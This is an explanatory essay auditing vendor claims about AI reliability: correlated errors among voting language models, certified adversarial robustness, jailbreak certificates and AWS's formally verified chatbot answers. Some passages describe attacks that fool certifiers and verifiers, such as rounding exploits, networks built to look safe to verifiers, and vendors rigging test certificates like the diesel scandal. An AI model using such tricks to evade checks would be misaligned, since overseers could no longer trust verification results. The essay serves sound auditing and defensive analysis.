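The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 700 per million tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

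Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from one university shared faults with programs from the other, so different training did not prevent them. The student with the most experience of this kind of software wrote one of the programs with shared faults.

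Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the voting method, blamed the result on a casual development process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They added that a NASA team had used a process close to the one the critics recommended and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

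Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said it didn't show that voting fails. They reported in their reply that a single version failed on 700 tests per million, while a vote among three versions failed on about 40. That is a large improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one test per million.

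Testing a particular set of programs for independence doesn't work at very low error rates, as Butler and Finelli (1991) explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about 1,000 times more often than if they failed independently, yet a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

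The same obstacle applies to language models. A correlation estimated from N tests is typically off by about 1/√N, so confirming that two voters' errors have a correlation below 0.00005 would take more than a billion graded steps. Pooling all 78 pairs among 13 voters would reduce that to roughly 15 million, still far more than testing the advertised error rate directly would take.

### How often language models share errors

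Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were correlated across models, and more strongly for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. If more accurate models continue to have more strongly correlated errors, better models will make fewer errors but won't remove the correlation.

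Later studies put numbers on it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

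Under this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if their errors were independent. These cases were hard to grade, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed. But the result was similar on a task in which models compared pairs of answers.

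Vendors usually respond to this problem by mixing models from different developers, as Lyzr recommends. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps with 15 models. They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Choosing two models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

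Gorbett and colleagues explain that models with high error rates will often be wrong together by chance, and they found that correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. In a system that aims for a few errors per million, chance contributes almost nothing, so correlation accounts for nearly all the errors that remain after voting.

Chen found correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 between models from different families on two sets of questions. These and Gorbett and colleagues' 0.26 are three to six times Lyzr's figure of 0.08. Using them in Theorem 4 would give 13,000 to 23,000 errors per million. All three come from harder questions than Lyzr's small steps, so they may not apply to those steps, but a buyer should ask how Lyzr arrived at its figure.

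A more direct measure is how often every model fails at once, because no vote can then produce the right answer. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems, and all 67 missed the same 17 problems (5.2 percent). Some of the official answers to those 17 may be wrong, and the newest models would probably solve some of them. The method is still sound for any set of models and needs only one set of graded answers.

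The assumption that wrong answers are diverse also fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting could not reliably select it.

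Numerical answers show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Unforeseeable events explain some of this correlation, but they also affect human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

Asking one model many times is cheaper than using several models, and Lyzr's paper allows it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs in which 53 people each collected 50 answers per question. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in about three-quarters of cases, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. A 4-1 vote is also 80 percent agreement. The questions were much harder than checking an invoice, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but the result shows that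 a model can repeat a mistake so consistently that the vote looks decisive.

### Two sensor systems in one car

Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, uses the same multiplication with better reasons to expect independence. *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a Mobileye article reposted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, compares the company's design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone. According to the article, the chance that both phones crash at the same moment is, "by all likelihood", the product of their separate chances of crashing. The article applies this to driving on the condition that Mobileye builds one complete system on cameras and a "completely independent" one on radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built development cars that can drive on either system alone.

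Independence would also reduce the test data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands, according to Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*. For example, about 30,000 hours without a failure would support a failure rate of one hour in 10,000 for each system. If two such systems fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, which is too rare for anyone to confirm by driving.

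The shortcut is very sensitive to the assumption that errors are independent. With an error correlation of just 0.01, the two systems would fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as if their errors were independent, and testing each system separately would not reveal the correlation.

Mobileye has a stronger case than Lyzr for a low correlation between errors, because cameras, radar and lidar sense the world in different ways. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume independence for physical faults in well-separated hardware, but not for design mistakes. Both of Mobileye's systems run software from the same company and operate in the same weather. Two systems can't form a majority when they disagree, so an auditor would want to know what the car does in that case, as well as every component the systems share.

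Mobileye words some of its claims carefully. In an announcement about its test cars, it wrote that the combination is "believed to deliver" a longer average time between failures. In an article on its safety method, it called a long time between failures critical but "not sufficient" to show that a self-driving system is safe.

### What voting does achieve

Voting removes the mistakes that only a minority of voters make. It cut failures about 18-fold for Knight and Leveson's programs. By Lyzr's own theorem and correlation, a vote among 13 cheap models would be wrong on 0.4 percent of steps, compared with 5 percent for one cheap model and 1 percent for the expensive model. A vendor could honestly advertise that improvement if it had measured it.

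The benefit depends on which models vote. Voting helps a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, but weaker models can outvote the best one, as they did on Colombian law. Kohli's panel of nine beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions and did worse than that member on two others. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model, and that the gains came from using models that fail on different questions rather than from adding more models.

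A split vote is also a useful warning. Ding found that agreement predicted correctness in every test, though weakly, and Kohli's judges were right 90.9 percent of the time when they were unanimous, compared with 72.0 percent overall. In one of Lyzr's case studies, models disagreed about how serious a security problem was, so a person reviewed it. This is a sensible use of voting, and it doesn't require independent errors. It does require someone to check a sample of the unanimous answers too, because models can agree on a wrong answer.

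A buyer can test the advertised rate with the same sample. At 3.4 errors per million, 1,000 randomly chosen steps would contain a wrong result only about one time in 300, so finding even one would be strong evidence against the claim.

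## What does "certified robust" rule out?

A change too faint for anyone to see can make an image classifier badly wrong. In a well-known example, a classifier recognized a photo of a panda but called it a gibbon after researchers added a carefully computed pattern. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) also lists eyeglasses that fool facial recognition, patches that make self-driving cars read stop signs as speed limit signs, and strings of gibberish that get chatbots to answer harmful requests.

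Researchers have tested many defenses against known attacks, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that, for a given input, the classifier gives the same answer to every other input within a stated distance, called the certified radius. No attack within that distance can change the answer, even one that hasn't been invented yet.

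### A vote among noisy copies

One way to get a certificate is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote like the systems in the previous section. The voters are noisy copies of a single input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the procedure for images:

1. Take any classifier and an image whose color values run from 0 (none) to 1 (full brightness).
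2. Copy the image and add random noise to every value. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma).
3. Label 100 such copies, and call the most common label A.
4. Label n fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count how many get label A.
5. From the count, compute pA, a lower bound on how often the classifier gives label A under this noise. Compute pB, an upper bound for every other label. The simplest choice is pB = 1 − pA.
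6. Compute the certified radius:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 because 99 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "panda". Allowing for sampling error, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, so

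r = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The method works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of "panda" labels can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues show that if an attacker moves the image a distance d, the share for any classifier is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ is the function that Φ⁻¹ reverses. In the example, a move of 1.0 leaves "panda" with at least 63 percent of the labels. At 1.16, the worst case reaches 50 percent, and "panda" could stop being the most common label.

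The proof assumes almost nothing about the classifier, so it works for networks that are too large for other methods. It also avoids the main problem with votes among different models, because the vendor draws fresh noise for each copy, which makes the votes independent by design. However, a classifier that remembers earlier inputs can receive a false certificate. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that changes its answer after a million calls.

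The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, not to the original classifier. A vendor that certifies the vote and then ships the original classifier to save computing time has no guarantee for its product.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the classifier has to recognize images through heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. "Certified accuracy" in this table is the share of test images that got the right label and a certificate of at least the given radius.

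| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These were the best results of their time, and later methods have improved on them. An auditor should still expect any such claim to include both columns.

### How large is a radius of 1.16?

The distance here is Euclidean, which researchers write as ℓ2. To compute it, square the change in each color value, add up the squares and take the square root. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value moves by

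1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, that is about three-quarters of one level. The attacker can instead make bigger changes to fewer values, but the radius runs out quickly:

| Change to the image | Distance | Covered by a radius of 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel's red value goes from 0 to full | 1.00 | Yes |
| The whole image gets one level brighter | 1.52 | No |
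| One pixel goes from black to white | 1.73 | No |
| A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels changes every value under it by 100 levels | 34 | No |

A good classifier will probably handle the second and third changes without trouble. The certificate just doesn't cover them.

Other certificates use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. A guarantee in one measure gives only a weak guarantee in the other. To cover every possible change of up to eight levels per value, an ℓ2 certificate for this image would need a radius of about 12, four times the largest in Cohen and colleagues' results. A vendor that quotes a radius without the distance measure has therefore not specified which changes the guarantee covers.

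### The confidence level over a million queries

Because smoothing relies on random samples, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues set this chance, α (alpha), to at most 0.001. At that rate, a service that issued a million certificates could expect up to 1,000 false ones. To exploit a false certificate, an attacker would still have to find a change that fits between the true radius and the stated one, which will usually be only slightly larger.

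A vendor can make α much smaller with little reduction in the largest radius the method can certify. When all 100,000 copies get the same label, that radius is 3.81σ at α = 0.001 and 3.59σ at α = 1 in 20 million, a loss of about 6 percent. At the stricter level, a million certificates would all be correct with a probability of at least 95 percent. Vendors therefore have little excuse for advertising a "guarantee" at α = 0.001 to customers who will make millions of queries.

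Computing time is a bigger obstacle. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photo, so a million photos would have taken about three and a half years. Newer hardware is faster, but a vendor may still prefer to certify only a set of test images and use a vote over far fewer copies of each image in daily use. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The customer then gets an answer but no radius. The test results indicate how often images like the customer's can be certified, but the customer's own image has not been certified.

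The program also abstains, giving no answer, when the small vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius may be able to force abstentions. These may not matter much for a spam filter, but they are a problem for a self-driving car, which needs an answer.

### Methods without random noise

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input value and calculates the range of possible outputs from each layer of the network. Suppose one unit computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible final score for "panda" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no change within the starting ranges can alter the answer. The method doesn't use sampling, so there is no α. However, it doesn't account for how values depend on each other.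 If a later unit subtracts x from itself, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify an answer that is stable.

*Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example from the engineering software company MathWorks, applies a refined version of this method to networks that advise aircraft how to steer to avoid a collision. In one encounter, with the aircraft 15,000 feet apart, the network advises a weak right turn. The software proved that this advice stays the same if both speeds vary by up to 3 percent. At 8 percent the result was inconclusive, but after the user split the range of one speed in half, the software proved that the advice stays the same in both halves.

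Lipschitz methods limit how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose "panda" leads the runner-up by 3 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 6 points per unit of distance. Then the answer can't change within a distance of 3/6 = 0.5. This check is fast enough to run on every query, but it needs a tight limit for the whole network. Developers usually get one by multiplying the limits of the separate layers. If each of ten layers has a limit that is 20 percent too high, the product is about six times too high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), and the certified radius is about six times too small. Developers therefore train networks to keep these limits tight. Mangal and colleagues add that the standard attention mechanism, on which most language models depend, has no such limit.

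### Stable, correct and clean

A certificate shows that an answer is stable. In a position paper, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that it doesn't show that the answer is correct or that the input is free of tampering. As an extreme example, if a classifier labels every image "cat", every image qualifies for a certificate of unlimited radius because no attacker can change the answer.

Certified accuracy exposes this trick because it counts only stable answers that are also correct. On 1,000 equally common categories, the "cat" program would score 0.1 percent. But measuring certified accuracy requires images with known labels, which a customer's new images don't have. Stability may still be a useful hint that an answer is correct, since Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that robustly trained models tend to be more accurate on inputs where their answers are stable.

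A network's answer should sometimes change when its inputs do. When MathWorks let the aircraft speeds vary by 25 percent, its software found a case in which the network switched from a weak right turn to "Clear-of-Conflict". MathWorks says this makes sense because the other aircraft was then so slow that nobody needed to turn. A network certified as robust over the whole 25 percent range would still have advised the unnecessary turn.

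A certificate describes the neighborhood of the image the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have altered. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images by more than the certified radius while keeping the changes hard to notice. The classifiers mislabeled the altered images and issued certificates for them, some with a larger radius than the original image had received. Ghiasi and colleagues say these certificates are technically correct. All the images close to the altered one get the same label, but that label is wrong.

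### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In a common number format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes out as 0 because the format can't store 16,777,217. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that an attacker can exploit such errors to change a model's answer while keeping the input within the certified radius. They proposed calculating certificates with intervals wide enough to contain the rounding error.

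Voráček and Hein designed a classifier to show that rounding errors can make a smoothing certificate wrong. The certified radius was 1.26, but the classifier's answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. Their corrected procedure takes almost no extra time on images, and its certificates were very similar to the old ones on the ordinary classifiers they tested. Rounding is therefore probably a minor problem for a vendor acting in good faith.

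A dishonest vendor that knows the test images in advance could arrange impressive false certificates for them. Voráček and Hein compare this risk to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. An auditor can guard against this fraud by choosing images the vendor hasn't seen and insisting on the corrected procedure.

Interval methods have a related problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the network that a verifier analyzes, which uses exact arithmetic, from the one that runs on a particular chip. Chips may add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. Szász and colleagues built networks that looked safe to the verifiers but misbehaved in a chosen computing environment. All the verifiers they tested were sound for the exact network, meaning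 that whatever they approved was true of it, and all of them missed the problem. These networks were also built to deceive. It is therefore worth asking which hardware and number format the proof covers, since a vendor may change either without changing the product's name.

### Is certification worth the trouble?

Mangal and colleagues defended certification two years before Cullen and colleagues' paper, but they concede that few companies use certified defenses and that the effect of this research on practice is unclear. They also acknowledge the complaint that the usual threat model is too weak, since real attackers don't limit themselves to tiny changes, and too strong, since attackers often can't control every pixel.

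Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's accuracy under attack, which is what a buyer planning for the worst needs. If it is 49 percent at radius 0.5, no attacker confined to that radius can push accuracy on similar images below about 49 percent, provided that such small changes never alter the right answer. A test against known attacks gives only an upper limit, because the next attack may be stronger.

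They also argue that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Ideally, a certificate would cover every image that looks the same to a person, but nobody can define "looks the same" precisely enough for a proof. A second AI model could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once.

The two papers come closest to contradicting each other on whether a certificate can show that an input is clean. Mangal and colleagues prove that an input certified by a live check is not an adversarial example, assuming the attacker stayed within the certified radius. Under that assumption, the original image also lies within that radius of the altered one, so both get the same label. Cullen and colleagues don't dispute the algebra, but a certificate doesn't show how far the attacker changed the image, and Ghiasi and colleagues' attacks went beyond the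 certified radius.

How useful a certificate is depends on whether something outside the proof limits how much the input can change. If an aircraft's speed sensor is accurate to within 3 percent, a proof that covers errors of up to 3 percent covers every reading the sensor can produce. But a person who uploads a photo to a website can change as much of it as they like, and the certificate rules out only the smallest attacks. Cullen and colleagues are right about the second case, which is the one most people will imagine when they read "certified robust".

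### Auditing two product pages

For any such claim, an auditor should establish five things:

- the distance measure, and whether it fits the changes that could occur in use
- the radius, in units the buyer can picture, with the confidence level if the method uses sampling
- whether the customer runs the same classifier that the vendor certified, including the noise and the vote
- whether the proof allows for rounding on the customer's hardware
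- which realistic attacks fall outside the radius

MathWorks' undated product page for its verification tools, *AI Verification Library*, opens with "Ensure robustness and reliability of AI models" and later describes "testing an infinite collection of inputs, proving prediction consistency despite perturbations". The second claim is largely accurate, because a range of pixel values contains infinitely many images (in exact arithmetic) and the proof covers all of them. But it leaves out that the user chooses the range and that each proof concerns one starting input.

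According to MathWorks' documentation for *verifyNetworkRobustness*, each check returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven". MathWorks also warns that, in rare cases, accumulated rounding errors can push the network's output outside the computed limits. Szász and colleagues studied this problem, and MathWorks deserves credit for mentioning it.

MathWorks' published results also show how much the outcome depends on the network and the range. All of these results are for small networks that classify handwritten digits. The second and third rows come from MathWorks' *Verify Robustness of Deep Learning Neural Network*.

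| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Algorithm | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for robustness | ±0.01 | Slower, more precise | 493 of 500 |
| Trained for robustness | ±0.05 | Default | 154 of 200 |
| Ordinary training | ±0.05 | Default | 0 of 200 |
| Trained for robustness | ±0.1 | Default | 38 of 500 |

All 200 results for the ordinary network were "unproven", so the 0 of 200 doesn't mean that it fails on every image. It does show that the software can't "ensure" robustness by itself. The developer has to train a robust network, and the software can then confirm some of that robustness. An auditor should also notice that the documentation's text mistakenly gives the allowed change in the last example as 0.01, while the code uses 0.1. Readers who rely on the text would think the product performs much worse than it does.

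At most, these pages show that the software can sometimes prove, for a given input, that no change within the user's limits would alter the network's answer, apart from rare rounding errors.

The French company Numalis sells a similar tool called Saimple. On its undated page *Neural network validation*, Numalis promises that "formal proof will be used to tackle examiner objections and ensure a smooth acceptance". A proof can answer the objection that testing might have missed a bad case within a given range, but not the objection that the vendor chose the wrong range. Numalis says that the user must specify the conditions of use and the possible disturbances, and that few of a customer's experts have the expertise to model them. An examiner should therefore spend more time on the specified conditions and disturbances than on the proof.

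### How far certificates reach for language models

The noise used for images doesn't carry over to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny numerical amount. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead proposes removing text at random. It leaves the developer's instructions and the chat template intact, and treats only the user's message as open to attack.

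A simple version of random removal shows what such a certificate can cover. Suppose each copy of a 100-word message keeps ten words chosen at random. If an attacker replaces five of the 100 words, about 58 percent of the copies contain none of the replacements, so the attacker can influence at most 42 percent of the votes. If more than 92 percent of the copies of the original message led to a refusal, a majority will still do so after the attack. With seven replaced words, the attacker can influence 53 percent of the votes, and no certificate is possible. Jailbreaks often run to whole paragraphs, far beyond this limit. The model also has to judge each message from a tenth of its words.

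Other recent certificates cover different changes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies answers against changes such as swapping words for synonyms, and reports tighter limits with less computation than earlier methods. If each of 20 words in a sentence has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰ versions of the sentence, or about 95 trillion, but none of them has another sentence added at the end.

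*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) deals with random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, with no attacker involved. Its method raises the share of examples that can be certified, but the paper leaves long answers to future work. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers generated text, including an AI agent's choice of tools, and describes its guarantees as the first of their kind. Those guarantees assume an attacker who tampers with the training data, so they don't protect against a malicious prompt.

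A certificate that covers every possible prompt appears to be impossible. On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems. Vassilev explains in the announcement that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. A chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly robust, like the classifier that always answers "cat", so the result can apply only to chatbots that remain useful.

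The proof doesn't conflict with the certificates above, because each covers only a limited set of changes. It also doesn't show that successful attacks are easy to find. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly and planning for quick recovery, to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. A vendor that follows this advice may have a well-defended chatbot, but it can't truthfully advertise the chatbot as certified against all jailbreaks.

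## What has been proved when a vendor says an AI answer is formally verified?

Formal verification means using logic to prove that something meets a written specification. Engineers have long used it to check chip designs and critical software, and some companies now offer it for a chatbot's answers. The vendor translates the rules and the answer into a formal language. A program called a solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

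### A leave policy in logic

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a page of documentation for the product audited below, contains a rule that makes a good small example:

(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

Under the rule, full-time employees who have worked for the company for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks a chatbot about leave, and it answers that they are eligible. The solver takes the rule and the two facts about the employee, adds the opposite of the answer ("not eligible"), and checks whether all of these can be true at once. They can't, because the rule makes the employee eligible, so the answer follows from the rule. This is a proof because the solver has excluded every possibility instead of trying a sample.

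The solver also checks whether the answer itself can be true. Together, the two checks sort answers into three kinds:

| Full-time employee's service | Chatbot's answer | Can it be false? | Can it be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Eligible | No | Yes | Valid |
| 18 months | Not eligible | Yes | No | Invalid |
| 9 months | Eligible | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable (neither proved nor refuted) |

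The solver's result in the last row is correct, even though it looks like a bug. The rule gives one way to be eligible and doesn't exclude others, so it doesn't by itself rule out leave for someone with nine months of service. Most people who read this rule in a handbook would assume that it excludes newcomers. If the company means that, somebody has to add it as a second rule.

The solver also doesn't check whether a rule matches the handbook. Suppose the handbook grants leave after "at least 12 months", while the formal rule requires more than 12. Tests with an 18-month employee will give the right result, because the rule is wrong only for someone who has worked exactly 12 months. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal logic, usually relies on a language model, which can easily make this kind of mistake.

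### Amazon's claim and the three steps behind it

AWS released Automated Reasoning checks on 6 August 2025. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" (large language models) and "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". AWS repeated the 99 percent figure on 16 June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) and promised "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". On its undated product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS offers "provably truthful responses".

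A percentage is an odd thing to find next to a proof, because a correct proof doesn't hold 99 percent of the time. The figure must describe some part of the product that nobody has proved. The product works in three steps:

1. A language model reads a document from the customer, such as an HR handbook, and extracts variables and rules. The customer can review and correct them.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and the answer into logic, using those variables.
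3. A solver checks the translated answer against the extracted rules.

The proof covers only the third step. AWS explains this clearly in its documentation, where it warns that the translation "may contain errors" and describes the solver's result as reliable "if the translation is correct". In "if, then" form, the guarantee is:

- A1: the extracted rules match the customer's real policy.
- A2: the translation captures what the user asked and what the chatbot answered.
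- A3: everything that matters to the answer has a variable.
- C: the answer follows from the policy.

A2 depends heavily on how the customer describes each variable. In one of AWS's examples, an employee mentions having worked at the company for two years. If the variable's description is just "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert two years to 24 months, or may leave the variable out. A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months.

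A3 fails in a different way. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the product may call this statement valid. It will probably also list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, but an application that reads only the verdict will miss that warning.

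The same page lists other limits. The product doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It supports only US English. It also works in "detect mode only", which means it reports its findings and leaves the customer's own software to block, rewrite or release the answer. A business could therefore use the product and still send its customers answers that the solver had refuted.

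AWS deserves credit for publishing these limits plainly, under a heading about what the checks don't do. It also included the main one in its 23 June 2026 announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, writing that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined".

That announcement introduced a tool that revises a policy so that it passes the customer's own tests. This is a sensible way to fix a policy, but passing those tests is then no longer evidence that the policy is right. Customers should hold some tests back and run them only after the revisions are finished.

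### What the 99 percent measures

AWS doesn't define the 99 percent in its launch announcement or in the longer accompanying blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Three months later, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) provided the closest published evidence, reporting that the system "exceeds 99% soundness". Most of the researchers work at AWS. AWS may have based its advertised figure on a different test, in which case it should publish that test.

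In logic, a sound checker makes no wrong approvals at all. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues explain that they use the word for a measured rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

They tested the system on questions about 59 documents. They kept 377 correct answers and made most of the 186 others by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. Each of the 563 answers went through the system three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions:

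| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

This table supports four very different percentages:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many decisions were not wrong approvals? (soundness) | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| How many decisions were right? (accuracy in the usual sense) | (169 + 548)/1,689 | 42% |
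| How many correct answers did the system approve? | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |
| How many approved answers were wrong? | 10/179 | 5.6% |

A customer who reads "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" will probably expect the system to recognize 99 percent of correct responses. In this test it recognized 15 percent and failed to approve 962 correct answers. The problem is in the advertisement, since An and colleagues report all of these figures openly.

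A system that approved nothing would score 100 percent on soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report the share of correct answers approved. Less obviously, a system that approved every answer from a chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time would score 99 percent on soundness, even though it would be worthless.

A doctor or bank clerk who sees the word "valid" needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. In the test, about one in 18 approved answers was wrong, but a third of all the answers tested were wrong, and a good chatbot would usually do better than that. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5 percent of the time and the system approves right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test. Out of 1,000 answers, it would approve about 143, of which about one would be wrong. That is a much lower error rate than the chatbot's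 own, but the customer would still need a plan for the other 857 answers, most of which would be correct.

An and colleagues say this is the right trade-off for regulated industries. Their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. If an answer isn't approved, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. This argument is a good defense of the product, but it doesn't justify using the word "accuracy".

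Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent on policies from six businesses. But each round also gives a wrong answer another chance to be approved. In a separate test with up to ten rounds, two other AI judges rated the soundness of the final decisions at 89.9 and 93.9 percent. Both judges had rejected many correct answers in the main test, so these figures are probably too low. A buyer who plans to use revision should still ask for an error rate that people measured after the last round.

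Ten wrong approvals are also too few to firmly establish "more than 99 percent". Even if the decisions were independent, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 1.0 percent. They weren't independent, because each answer went through three times and a mistake could easily repeat.

The system's default setting required all three translating models to agree. When only two had to agree, wrong approvals rose from 10 to 14. AWS lets customers choose this threshold, so a customer who lowers it can't rely on the 99.4 percent figure.

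#### What the solver adds

An and colleagues also tested language models that judged the answers directly, without a solver. When three judgments had to be unanimous, the models approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. The system with the solver approved a third as many wrong answers, but fewer than half as many correct ones. The difference in the share of approvals that were wrong is small: 7.6 percent for the models alone and 5.6 percent for the system with the solver.

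The solver helps most with rules that interact. In one invented example, a park charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee on any discount. Visitors can cover up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value in blocks of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 percent off. A 10 percent tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot says this isn't enough.

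The chatbot is wrong, because a visitor who gives up part of the discount and uses $15 of credits pays $35.34, while the visit costs $35.75 without credits. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver found the cheaper combination because it searches every combination. Newer models might find it too, but they wouldn't supply a proof that a separate program can check.

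#### What human review adds

The main test was hard for the product because it used rules that no person had reviewed. In a case study, An and colleagues spent several person-hours correcting the rules extracted from the airline Ryanair's refund policy. Soundness rose from 96.8 to 100 percent, and the share of correct answers that the product approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent.

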